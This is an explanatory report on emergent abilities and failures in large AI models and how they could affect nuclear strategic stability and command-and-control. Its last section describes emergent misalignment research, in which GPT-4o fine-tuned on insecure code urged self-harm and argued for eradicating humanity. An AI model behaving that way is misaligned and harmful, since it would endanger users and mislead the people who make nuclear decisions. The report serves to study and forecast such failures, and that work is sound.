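# Emergent capabilities and failures of large AI systems and their effect on strategic stability

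## What are emergent properties, and what is strategic stability?

A large AI system is a general-purpose model trained with very large amounts of data and computing power, together with the software, tools and people through which it acts. Such systems sometimes acquire abilities that their builders did not specify, and sometimes fail in ways that nobody can trace to a single faulty part. Researchers call these abilities and failures emergent. Strategic stability, a term from nuclear strategy, is a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have no incentive to strike first or escalate to nuclear use, even in a crisis. Armed forces are bringing AI into intelligence, planning and warning of attack, so unexpected behaviour in a model can affect the people who decide about nuclear weapons.

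### How a large model is trained

AI models develop their abilities through training, rather than having developers write them line by line. Developers start with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, explains that an algorithm adjusts these weights when the network makes mistakes on its training data, and the network comes to detect patterns that no programmer put there. A language model is trained on text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) note that many people were surprised that this training produced grammar, computer code and factual recall.

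The loss measures those mistakes. For each word in the text, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The model's loss is the average over the whole text. A model that gave the right word a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on that word, and a model that gave it one chance in a hundred has a loss of 4.6. Training lowers the average. But the average covers recipes, court judgments, chemistry and everything else in the data, so a small fall can hide a large gain in one skill, and the average alone does not show which skill improved.

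Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per weight per token of training text. For example, training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Researchers usually use "scale" to mean some mixture of weights, data and compute.

AI models can gain new abilities without getting bigger, so size is no longer the only thing to watch. In post-training, developers take a model that has finished its long initial training run and train it further on smaller, selected sets of examples and tasks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

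A language model on its own only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools and run it in a loop. The model writes a command, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. The agent can then search files, send messages or operate other programs with little human oversight, which gives people less chance to step in before a mistake does harm.

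### Three meanings of "emergent"

In 2022 Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, finds that this is the most common definition in the academic literature. Three-digit addition was an early example. Krakauer and colleagues recount that a model with six billion weights got 1% of the sums right, a model with 13 billion got 8%, and a model with 175 billion got 80%. Researchers still disagree about how much of such a jump comes from the model and how much from the way they score the test.

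"Emergent misalignment" is a different phenomenon, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, without changing its size, leads to harmful behaviour across many unrelated subjects. In the 2025 case that gave the phenomenon its name, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

In its oldest sense, which is not specific to AI, emergence occurs when many parts interact, each following its own simple rule, and the whole does something that none of the parts does alone. Each bird in a flock avoids crowding its neighbours, matches their direction and stays near them, and the flock as a whole steers around obstacles. Insects leave chemical traces that help the colony allocate its labour efficiently. AI agents that respond to one another could similarly produce collective behaviour, including behaviour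 that none of their owners wanted.

Krakauer and colleagues think that writers on AI use the word "emergent" too loosely. They argue that in complexity science, a property is emergent when a system has organised itself so that a new and simpler description predicts it. For example, engineers can describe a flowing liquid by bulk quantities such as mass and pressure, and ignore the molecules. Emergence in this sense doesn't have to be sudden or surprising, and by this standard many so-called emergent abilities are just things that a model has learned. This seems right as a point about vocabulary, but it does little to reassure a commander who relies on the model, because the ability or flaw was still missing from the specification and the earlier tests.

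The three meanings call for different kinds of testing. Testers can find a new ability by testing each new model from scratch, if they think of the right question. They will miss emergent misalignment if they test only the subject the model was trained on. No test of a single system can find behaviour that arises between systems. Harm from any of these sources is an emergent failure if nobody can trace it to one faulty part. An isolated fault, by contrast, sits in one component or unit, where engineers can contain and repair it.

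### The incentive to strike first

Much of the theory of nuclear stability goes back to Thomas Schelling, an American strategist who described in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how the fear of a surprise attack can cause one. Acton (2013) explains in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* that if one side's nuclear weapons can destroy the other's, striking first may bring real advantages, and in a crisis each government must weigh the risk of striking against the risk of waiting to be struck. Strategists use the term "counterforce" for an attack on an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities. A state that could absorb such an attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons has a second-strike capability. States protect this capability largely by moving and hiding their weapons on submarines and road-mobile launchers.

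A simplified calculation shows why this capability matters. Suppose a government expects a loss of W if its opponent strikes first, a loss of F if it strikes first itself, and no loss if neither strikes. If it puts the chance of an enemy attack at p, waiting carries an expected loss of pW and striking first a loss of F, so it has an incentive to strike once p is greater than F/W. For illustration, let W be 100. If the opponent could retaliate almost in full, F might be 95, and the government would have to be more than 95% sure of an attack before it had an incentive to strike. If the government could destroy most of the opponent's weapons before launch, F might drop to 40, and the threshold would drop to 40%. An opponent that works this out has more to fear and more reason to strike early, which raises p on both sides. AI could lower F by improving the tracking of hidden launchers, or raise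 p by producing a false warning.

Cold War analysts built much more elaborate models of nuclear exchanges, and Acton's criticism of them also applies to this small one. They captured only first-strike stability, which depends on technical characteristics of the forces such as the hardness of silos, the accuracy of missiles and the quality of interceptors. Crisis stability is broader, and exists when neither side has, or believes it has, a reason to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to. Emotion, bad advice, misperception and poor communication can all destroy it even when the weapons are safe from attack. Acton therefore calls first-strike stability necessary but not sufficient for crisis stability. Pollack, however, treated the two terms as synonyms in a 2017 talk to physicists. The distinction is worth keeping for AI because a misleading decision aid could undermine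 crisis stability without making either side's weapons more vulnerable.

Arms-race stability is the absence of a similar incentive to build up nuclear forces. Acton argues that it is the same phenomenon over a longer timescale. A state that fears a first strike can fire within minutes. Within hours it can raise its alert level, as China did in October 1969 when Defence Minister Lin Biao feared a Soviet attack. Over months it can move weapons it already has. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba apparently in part because he learned in early 1962 that the United States had examined a first-strike plan. Over years, a state that fears a first strike can build more weapons.

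### Narrow and broad definitions

"Strategic stability" has never had a settled definition. Acton reports that Edward Warner, a Pentagon representative at the New START arms-control talks, distinguished three uses of the term. The narrowest concerns incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build more of them. A broader use means the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and the broadest means a world in which states live in harmony. Writing in 2013, Acton found American usage the most consistent and usually narrow, and Russian usage hard to pin down. Chinese writers were debating whether the concept could apply between powers as unequal as China and the United States. The two superpowers had once agreed on a fairly precise meaning in the *Soviet-United States Joint Statement* (1990), which gave priority to highly survivable weapons and to removing incentives for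 a nuclear first strike.

Christopher Ford, a former US State Department official, makes a case for the broader senses in *USIP's Clarion Call on Strategic Stability*. He argues that the policy community has hurt itself by focusing for so long on first-strike stability alone, when much else helps prevent full-scale war. Acton replies to this sort of criticism that the narrow concept was never meant to explain why wars start. It describes one path to nuclear use clearly enough that people can argue about whether a given weapon makes that path more likely.

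This report uses "strategic stability" in a narrow sense, close to the one in the *Introduction* to a 2026 roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review*, to mean that rivals deter each other and have no incentive to escalate to nuclear use. This definition is slightly broader than Acton's, which counts only first use motivated by fear of the other side's attack. It also covers a government that is losing a conventional war and considers using a nuclear weapon to stop the defeat. It includes false alarms too, because a leader who believes that missiles are on their way has an incentive to fire whether or not the missiles exist. The underlying idea, as Michael Horowitz explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, is that stability does not rule out war, but war should come only when somebody deliberately chooses it.

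### Command and control

A missile that can survive an attack is a deterrent only if someone can still order its launch. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the collection of sensors, networks, people and procedures through which nuclear forces receive warnings and orders. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists the five functions that the Pentagon assigns to the US system: monitoring the situation, planning, making decisions, directing the forces, and keeping them trained and ready. The system has more than 250 components, including early-warning satellites, radars, radio links and airborne command posts. Separate programmes added these over decades without an overall design, and the system is often called a "patchwork".

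American nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) has to meet what officials call the "always/never" requirement: the forces must always be able to carry out a launch the president orders, and a weapon must never go off by accident or without that order. Cortino and Murphy describe these two demands as opposed. A warning system tuned to miss nothing will tend to raise more false alarms, while one tuned to avoid false alarms may warn too late. There is little time to tell a real attack from a false alarm, since an intercontinental missile can arrive in about half an hour. An attacker may also target NC3 directly, so Acton's account of stability includes conventional weapons that could destroy an opponent's nuclear forces or its ability to operate them.

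### Three ways a conflict escalates

Forrest Morgan, Karl Mueller and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, define escalation in *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008) as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. In deliberate escalation, the familiar kind, a government knowingly crosses the threshold, expecting to gain. Germany did this in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare, hoping to cripple the British war economy.

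Inadvertent escalation also starts with a deliberate act, but the government that orders it does not intend to escalate. In late 1950, United Nations forces drove into North Korea. American leaders had considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. China had tried to signal that it would, but too subtly, and it then entered the war. Accidental escalation begins with an act that leaders neither ordered nor intended. On 24 August 1940, German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force deliberately raided Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.

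Threats may deter deliberate escalation, but they cannot deter a government that does not realise it is escalating. For inadvertent escalation, RAND recommends making each side's thresholds clear, and for accidents it recommends training, rules of engagement and firm control of one's own forces. AI could contribute to either kind of unintended escalation. An autonomous weapon that attacks the wrong ship would be an accident. The escalation would be inadvertent if a planning model recommended a strike on a radar that also serves the enemy's nuclear warning system, and a commander deliberately approved the strike without learning of that second role from the model's output or the staff.

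### Cotton's warning

In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which directs American nuclear forces, spoke at a defence technology conference. He called for research into the risks of "cascading effects of AI models, emergent and unexpected behaviors", and of the indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making (Cotton, 2024, *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*).

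That was one sentence in a speech that mostly argued for more AI. Cotton wanted better data, faster analysis and decision-support tools under human leadership, and he insisted that AI must never make the decisions itself. He described no incident and did not define "emergent", so his words could cover any of the three meanings. They are evidence that the officer responsible for the forces thought the problem was real and the research unfinished. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* cites the same speech in arguing for a standard way to assess such risks, and notes that early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI.

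Cotton did not explain "indirect integration" either. A natural reading is that AI can influence a nuclear decision from outside NC3, through an intelligence summary, a conventional targeting tool or an estimate of what the other side is about to do. A rule that reserves the launch order for a human does not prevent this influence, because the model's output may already have shaped what that person believes.

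## Do capabilities of large AI models appear suddenly, and can they be predicted?

Military planners who build a large AI model into a warning or planning system need some idea of what the next version will be able to do. Before training a large model, developers can estimate its loss, the average error in predicting text, from the losses of smaller models. They are much worse at forecasting particular abilities. Researchers also disagree about whether abilities arrive suddenly or only look sudden because of how testers score them.

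### The 2022 definition

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines emergent abilities by the shape of a graph of test scores against scale, usually measured as training compute. The score stays close to that of random guessing over a long range of model sizes, then rises well above it past some threshold. Someone who saw only the flat part of the graph could not have predicted the rise by extrapolating from it.

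The models in the three-digit addition example belonged to GPT-3, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2020. Wei and colleagues put the threshold for these sums at 13 billion weights, although the model of that size got only 8% of them right. So an ability can be "present" by this definition long before it is reliable.

The threshold also varies between models. On a similar arithmetic test, GPT-3 started to beat chance at about 2 × 10²² operations of training compute, while LaMDA, a Google model family, needed about five times as much. Wei and colleagues expect better training data to lower the threshold, and they do not treat the scale at which an ability appears as fixed.

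Experts can also misjudge why performance stays flat as models grow. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning. GPT-3's developers suspected the model's architecture or its training objective, and proposed training a differently designed model of similar size. Google later beat chance on the test by scaling PaLM, a model of the same general design as GPT-3, to 540 billion weights.

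### The mirage argument

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps come from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and gets credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

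| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

When only complete answers count, models get almost none right at first and then their scores rise rapidly from 11% to 90%, even though the same models improve steadily when scored by the number of wrong tokens.

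The same arithmetic makes GPT-3's improvement at three-digit addition look much less sudden. If every answer is treated as three digits long, scores of 1%, 8% and 80%, at 6, 13 and 175 billion weights, correspond to getting each digit right about 22%, 43% and 93% of the time. Per-digit accuracy rose by about 19 percentage points per doubling of size between the first two models, and by about 13 points per doubling between the second and third. The apparent jump from 8% to 80% therefore came while per-digit accuracy was improving more slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that digit errors are not really independent, as this calculation assumes (a mistaken carry, for example, can also spoil the next digit), but they find that the approximation reproduces the shape of the published graphs.

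Schaeffer and colleagues also attribute apparent jumps in capability to small tests. A model that gets each token right half the time will produce about one perfect ten-token answer in a thousand, so it would probably score zero on a 200-question test. When they generated more questions on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition for GPT-3, every model in the family, including the smallest, scored above chance.

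The researchers also checked BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language-model tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had identified there appeared under just two scoring rules: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives full marks if the right option has the highest probability. The multiple-choice grade can jump from 0 to 1 when a small change in probability moves the right option into first place. Both rules are very common in language tests, so the 92% figure alone is weaker evidence than it seems. The LaMDA results are more direct evidence, because the model's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the researchers rescored the same outputs with a continuous measure. They also created apparent jumps in image-processing networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of any, just by choosing a harsh scoring rule.

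Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, small models assigned more probability to the right answers as model size increased, even while their scores stayed flat. But they could not predict from this at what scale the scores would rise.

The mirage argument is convincing for long answers with all-or-nothing marking, but that doesn't make the jump harmless. In military work, the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, because a ten-digit map reference with one wrong digit marks a different place and a ten-step plan can fail at any step. If a model's accuracy per step rises gradually from 90% to 99%, its users may experience a sudden change in what they can delegate to it. As the argument implies, they can anticipate this change by measuring accuracy step by step, but only if they know which task to measure.

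### A threshold in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested whether sudden jumps in ability still appear when the scoring method changes. They trained more than 30 language models from scratch, with between 300 million and 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and gave them 12 tests. A model's size affected its scores only by changing its loss, a measure of its error in predicting text. A small model trained for longer scored about the same as a large one with the same loss.

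On eight of the tests, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the four harder tests, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then gradually improved. These were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, a similar Chinese exam, and mathematics word problems in English and Chinese. Du and colleagues were surprised that the threshold was about the same on such different tests.

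They then rescored the two exams with continuous measures. The probability that the models gave to the right option also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used, adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. With four options, a model that puts 25% on each scores (0.75)² + 3 × (0.25)² = 0.75, while one that is certain of a wrong option scores 2. While the loss was still above the threshold, the models' Brier scores improved smoothly, but never beyond the 0.75 that a pure guesser would get. A Brier score can therefore improve smoothly because a model is becoming less overconfident, even if it isn't learning any answers. This is a good reply to the LaMDA result, at least until someone compares those curves with the guessing level.

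Du and colleagues define an ability as emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. In symbols, the score above chance is zero while the loss L is at or above a threshold η, and f(L) once L is below η, where f rises as L falls. The link to size comes from a standard scaling law for a fixed amount of training text:

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

N is the number of weights, L∞ is a floor that the loss cannot go below however large the model is, and N₀ and α are constants fitted to data. If α were 0.3, for example, halving the gap between the loss and its floor would take about ten times as many weights. A developer could train several successively larger models on the flat part of the curve and cross the threshold with the next one.

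This version of emergence is milder than the popular one, since scores start to climb at the threshold rather than leap. It is also of limited use for forecasting. The figure of 2.2 applies only to that mixture of text and that tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens), and researchers can find a threshold only after some model has crossed it. Du and colleagues add that there may be no further tipping points at larger scales.

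### Luck in training

Most scaling graphs use only one trained model at each size, because training is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained the same small models many times, each time with a different random seed, a number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. In one experiment, they taught networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each network size, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one of networks that had learned to add the longer numbers and one of networks that had largely failed.

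The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. A researcher with only one run at each size could still see a jump if one model fell in the low cluster and the next in the high one. Suppose models of three sizes have a 20%, 50% and 80% chance of learning a skill. A developer who trains one of each has a 32% chance of finding the skill only in the largest model, which would look like a threshold at that size. The developer also has an 8% chance of finding it in the smallest and largest models but not the middle one.

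Zhao and colleagues did find one abrupt change. Below a minimum size, no network learned to add the longer numbers, but just above it a few learned to do so very well. This minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. When a small model fails, the developer may therefore have had an unlucky run, and other models of the same size may succeed.

The clusters did not disappear under continuous scoring. In another experiment, the researchers reset the final layers of a half-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, an openly available language model, to random values and trained it again on news text mixed with exam questions. With 10% exam questions, some of the 80 runs stayed near zero on MMLU because they never learned to give a valid answer, while others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The loss on the exam questions also split into clusters. A version three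 times as large reliably reached at least the guessing level. Much of this result reflects learning the format of a multiple-choice exam, so it is weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning.

The grammar experiment is more worrying for anyone who has to trust a model. Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct English rule and a simpler wrong one. They then tested the networks on sentences where the two rules give different results. Most of the larger networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%, so networks with the same design and training data followed opposite rules on unfamiliar input. Test results for one model may therefore be a poor guide to another that the same developer trains in the same way. Whether the very largest models vary this much is unknown, because training one 80 times would cost far too much.

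### Emergence without a jump

Krakauer and colleagues, who define emergence by a new and simpler description of a system, would not accept a test score as proof either way. They want evidence of a coarse-grained structure inside the network, meaning a small number of variables that do the work and let an observer ignore the individual weights. They list five signs, at least some of which should be present:

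- a new organisation that appears as parts are added
- a rapid transition to such an organisation
- compressed internal representations that the model uses
- new building blocks for encoding regularities
- the use of what was learned on one task to solve others

Emergence does not require a sudden jump in capability. One possible example is OthelloGPT, a network that researchers trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board inside the network, although nobody had shown it a board or scaled it up. Krakauer and colleagues are cautious even about this case. Another study described the representation as a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that the network used it to choose moves.

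A sudden jump in performance is also not enough to show emergence. A computer program that lacks its last control loop may not work at all until the loop is added. Its score then jumps, but Krakauer and colleagues would not call the result emergent. They also doubt that jumps in language models are comparable to water freezing or boiling. Physicists usually vary one quantity, such as temperature, while "scale" in a language model combines billions of interdependent weights with a vast amount of human text full of facts and rules. If the text already contains most of what a model later does, people may be surprised by the model because they underestimated how much the text contained.

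Suppose a model fails at planning a supply convoy and its larger successor succeeds. Wei and colleagues would call the ability emergent if smaller models had all scored near chance. Schaeffer and colleagues would score each step of the plans and expect to find gradual improvement. Du and colleagues would compare the two models' losses, and Zhao and colleagues would retrain both models with new random seeds. Krakauer and colleagues would look inside the network for a compact representation of roads, loads and fuel.

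These approaches mostly answer different questions, so several can be right at once. The main disagreement is over whether continuous scoring removes the jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues show that it often does, particularly in arithmetic, but Du and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues each found cases in modest-sized models where it does not. On this evidence, scoring explains many of the early reports of sudden jumps, but not every threshold. Krakauer and colleagues' definition is the hardest to apply, but it would be the most useful to an engineer, because a compact description of how a model works could predict its behaviour on untested inputs.

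### Why loss is easier to forecast than ability

Wei and colleagues note that scaling curves for the loss have held across more than seven orders of magnitude. A developer can train a few small models, fit a curve, and estimate the loss of a much larger one. Some of this regularity arises because the loss is an average over many predictions. If 10,000 small skills each switched on abruptly at a different point in training, each would lower the average only slightly, so the loss would fall smoothly.

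Experiments are consistent with this explanation. Across 80 runs, Zhao and colleagues found that the distribution of training loss had a single smooth peak, while the loss on exam questions fell into clusters. Du and colleagues used a rank correlation to measure how closely test scores followed the loss, where −1 means that a lower loss always goes with a higher score. The correlation was −0.996 for trivia but only −0.80 for MMLU. So a forecast that uses compute to predict loss, and then loss to predict ability, is least reliable at the second step, especially for abilities that have thresholds.

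According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers cannot yet tell whether new prediction methods will solve this problem, and they disagree about how unpredictable the leaps are.

### Abilities that developers draw out later

Even if loss perfectly predicted ability, the prediction would cover only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Some abilities stay hidden in a model until someone finds the right way to use it. For example, the safety report notes that performance at adding large numbers jumped once people prompted models to work step by step. Wei and colleagues found that this kind of prompting beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with more than about 10²³ operations, so tests on smaller models would not have revealed its benefit.

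Training models to follow instructions showed a similar pattern. In one experiment, it made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only at around 100 billion. Other researchers soon got the benefit in smaller models of a different design. Krakauer and colleagues also mention a proposal that many supposedly emergent abilities come from larger models making better use of examples in the prompt, combined with instruction training. If that is right, several surprises may share one cause, which may be easier to track than each ability alone.

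Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful outputs, has since become a major source of new ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss, GPT-4o, which had a capability score of 127, and o3, which had a score of 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, so the pretraining loss alone would not have revealed it.

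Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much open-weight models improve without a drop in pretraining loss. Among models with the same loss, capability scores rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier, where the loss could also fall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. If it does, a substantial part of capability progress is not reflected in pretraining loss.

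Test results also depend on the tools and number of attempts a model is allowed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that capabilities sped up at about the time when developers began to use more reinforcement learning, let models compute for longer before answering, and trained them to write out their reasoning. Three of its four measures showed the acceleration. The fourth, from a programming test that allows five attempts and no external tools, followed a single straight line. Epoch AI suggests that recent training may not have targeted such restricted settings. A test result describes a model together with its prompts, tools and computing power, so another user with a better set-up may get more out of the same weights.

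Developers may be able to find latent abilities early by deliberately drawing them out. Snell and colleagues (2024), cited by Zhao and colleagues, trained models directly on a task thought to be emergent and saw the ability appear at smaller scales than before. A developer could use this method to test early for what a larger model may do without that training, but only if somebody has thought of the task.

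### Warning signs inside the network

The most precise forecasts so far come from looking inside a model during training. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), Howe studied induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. If "red seven" appeared earlier in a text and "red" comes up again, a model with this ability predicts "seven". The network usually builds this ability in two steps. One component, called a previous-token head, learns to record which token came before each token. A later component uses these records to find the earlier "red" and copy what followed.

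Howe trained 30 small language models with identical settings but different random seeds, and recorded when the previous-token head formed in each. The timing of its formation predicted almost perfectly the order in which the models acquired induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977. It typically gave 975 training steps of warning, or about 15% of the training run. The best published alternative would have predicted that all 30 models would acquire induction at the same time.

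Howe then tested the forecasting rule, unchanged, on two settings that had not been used to design it. Induction appeared within the predicted interval in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs on a different artificial language. The rule gave no false alarms in either setting.

In a harder test, Howe built a language in which recording the previous token is useful even without induction, and trained ten models that could not develop induction. The simple rule gave a false alarm for all ten. A stricter rule, which looked for a combination of internal signs, gave none, but writing it required understanding how induction works. The method applies to abilities whose internal precursors researchers already know, and so far only in small models. Nobody has a comparable list of precursors for military deception or finding weaknesses in an enemy's network. The method also would not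 predict emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model's behaviour worse on unrelated subjects, unless somebody first identified a precursor for it.

### The 2026 acceleration in pretraining loss

Companies seldom publish the loss of their best models. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, disclosed the company's figures since GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. It proposed that developers use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. Perplexity equals e raised to the power of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which the model is choosing.

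OpenAI measured each model's loss, before any further training, on a fixed set of its own computer code kept out of the training data. Overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Later models went below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, compared with 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the model at 0.76.

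The gains look small for such a difference in ability. One possible reason is that the scaling law has a floor, so a small drop in loss can close much of the remaining gap. If the lowest achievable loss on this code were 0.6, for example, GPT-3.5 would have been 0.39 above it, and the step to GPT-4 would have removed about a fifth of that gap. A later step of the same size, from 0.76 to 0.68, would remove half of what remained. The true floor is unknown, so nobody can say how much a further fall of 0.01 would matter.

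In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the pretraining loss of 13 models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines to the data and found a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times faster. A fall from 0.8 to 0.7 would take about four and a half years at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one. Evaluators would therefore have less time to study one level of ability before models reached the next.

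The steep line covers less than a year and has several possible explanations. A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then solved its problems, so the gains from two years of ordinary research arrived at once. If so, the rate should slow again once those delayed gains run out. gw offers this as the default explanation and does not claim that it is certainly true.

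The record gives this some support. In the chart discussed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss, though they came out almost three years apart. Mowshowitz infers that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models. He also reports doubts about the measurements. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort the comparison, and the researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. A catch-up effect seems the simplest explanation for at least part of the break, and a few more models should show whether the steep line continues.

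In December Anthropic, a rival developer, published its own curve, which also falls over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that it does not reflect reinforcement learning. A slower fall in loss would therefore not guarantee slower progress in what models can do.

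The published curves also don't show which capabilities to expect at each level. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once the loss on OpenAI's code reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but the forecast doesn't specify which ones. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

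## What failures have emerged in large AI systems?

Failures, much like abilities, are hard to predict because testers have to think of the right question first. Researchers have produced some failures on purpose by training a model on bad examples and checking what else changed. Others arose unplanned in agents that companies were training or testing. The failures produced on purpose are easier to explain because researchers can repeat them with one detail changed, but they are weaker evidence of how often such failures happen in practice.

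### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues ran the insecure-code experiment that gave emergent misalignment its name. They took GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to behave safely, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the resulting model gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for eradicating humanity.

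Betley and colleagues had a second AI model grade each answer from 0 to 100 for both alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the resulting misalignment rates as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. The 6% figure is fairer because the researchers had fixed those 48 questions in advance.

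As a control, the researchers presented the same faulty code as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. So the effect depended on both the code and what the examples implied about why someone would write it.

Researchers already knew that fine-tuning, even on harmless data, can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The model that Betley and colleagues tested went further and offered harmful advice to people who had not asked for any. A filter for violent or hateful text would not have flagged its training data. They detected the problem by asking the model about subjects other than those in that data.

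Later experiments produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and tips on extreme sports. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also produced it with chemistry answers from a public question-and-answer site. The most down-voted answers caused more broad misalignment, but even the most up-voted ones caused some.

### Why a lesson about code might spread

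One explanation is that models may have learned from human text that a writer's traits tend to go together. Somebody who hides security holes in a customer's code, for example, is probably untrustworthy in other ways too. Training on such code would then shift a model towards imitating a bad kind of author on every subject. This persona explanation fits the control well, since a teacher who writes faulty code for a class has an innocent reason.

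A rival explanation is that the spread is a side effect of training. Fine-tuning changes many weights at once, and some of those that make insecure code more likely also affect unrelated answers. Other researchers suspect that the new training overwrites the earlier safety training and lets older patterns from internet text resurface. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) summarises another proposal, that behaving badly in general is an easier and more stable solution for the network to learn than behaving badly on only one task.

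If the persona account is right, the relevant structure should exist before anyone trains the model on bad data. Nadaf tested this in July 2026 on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter open-weight model. The model processed the same response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing a carefully cautious speaker. Because the response was identical, any difference in the network's internal activity reflected who was supposed to be speaking. For each subject, Nadaf found the few directions that accounted for most of these differences, which together define a subspace. The subspaces for four unrelated subjects overlapped by 51%, compared with 0.08% for random ones.

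Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while deleting this subspace from its internal activity at every step. This reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while deleting a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the pattern to the original model, without any harmful training, raised the rate to as high as 45.4%.

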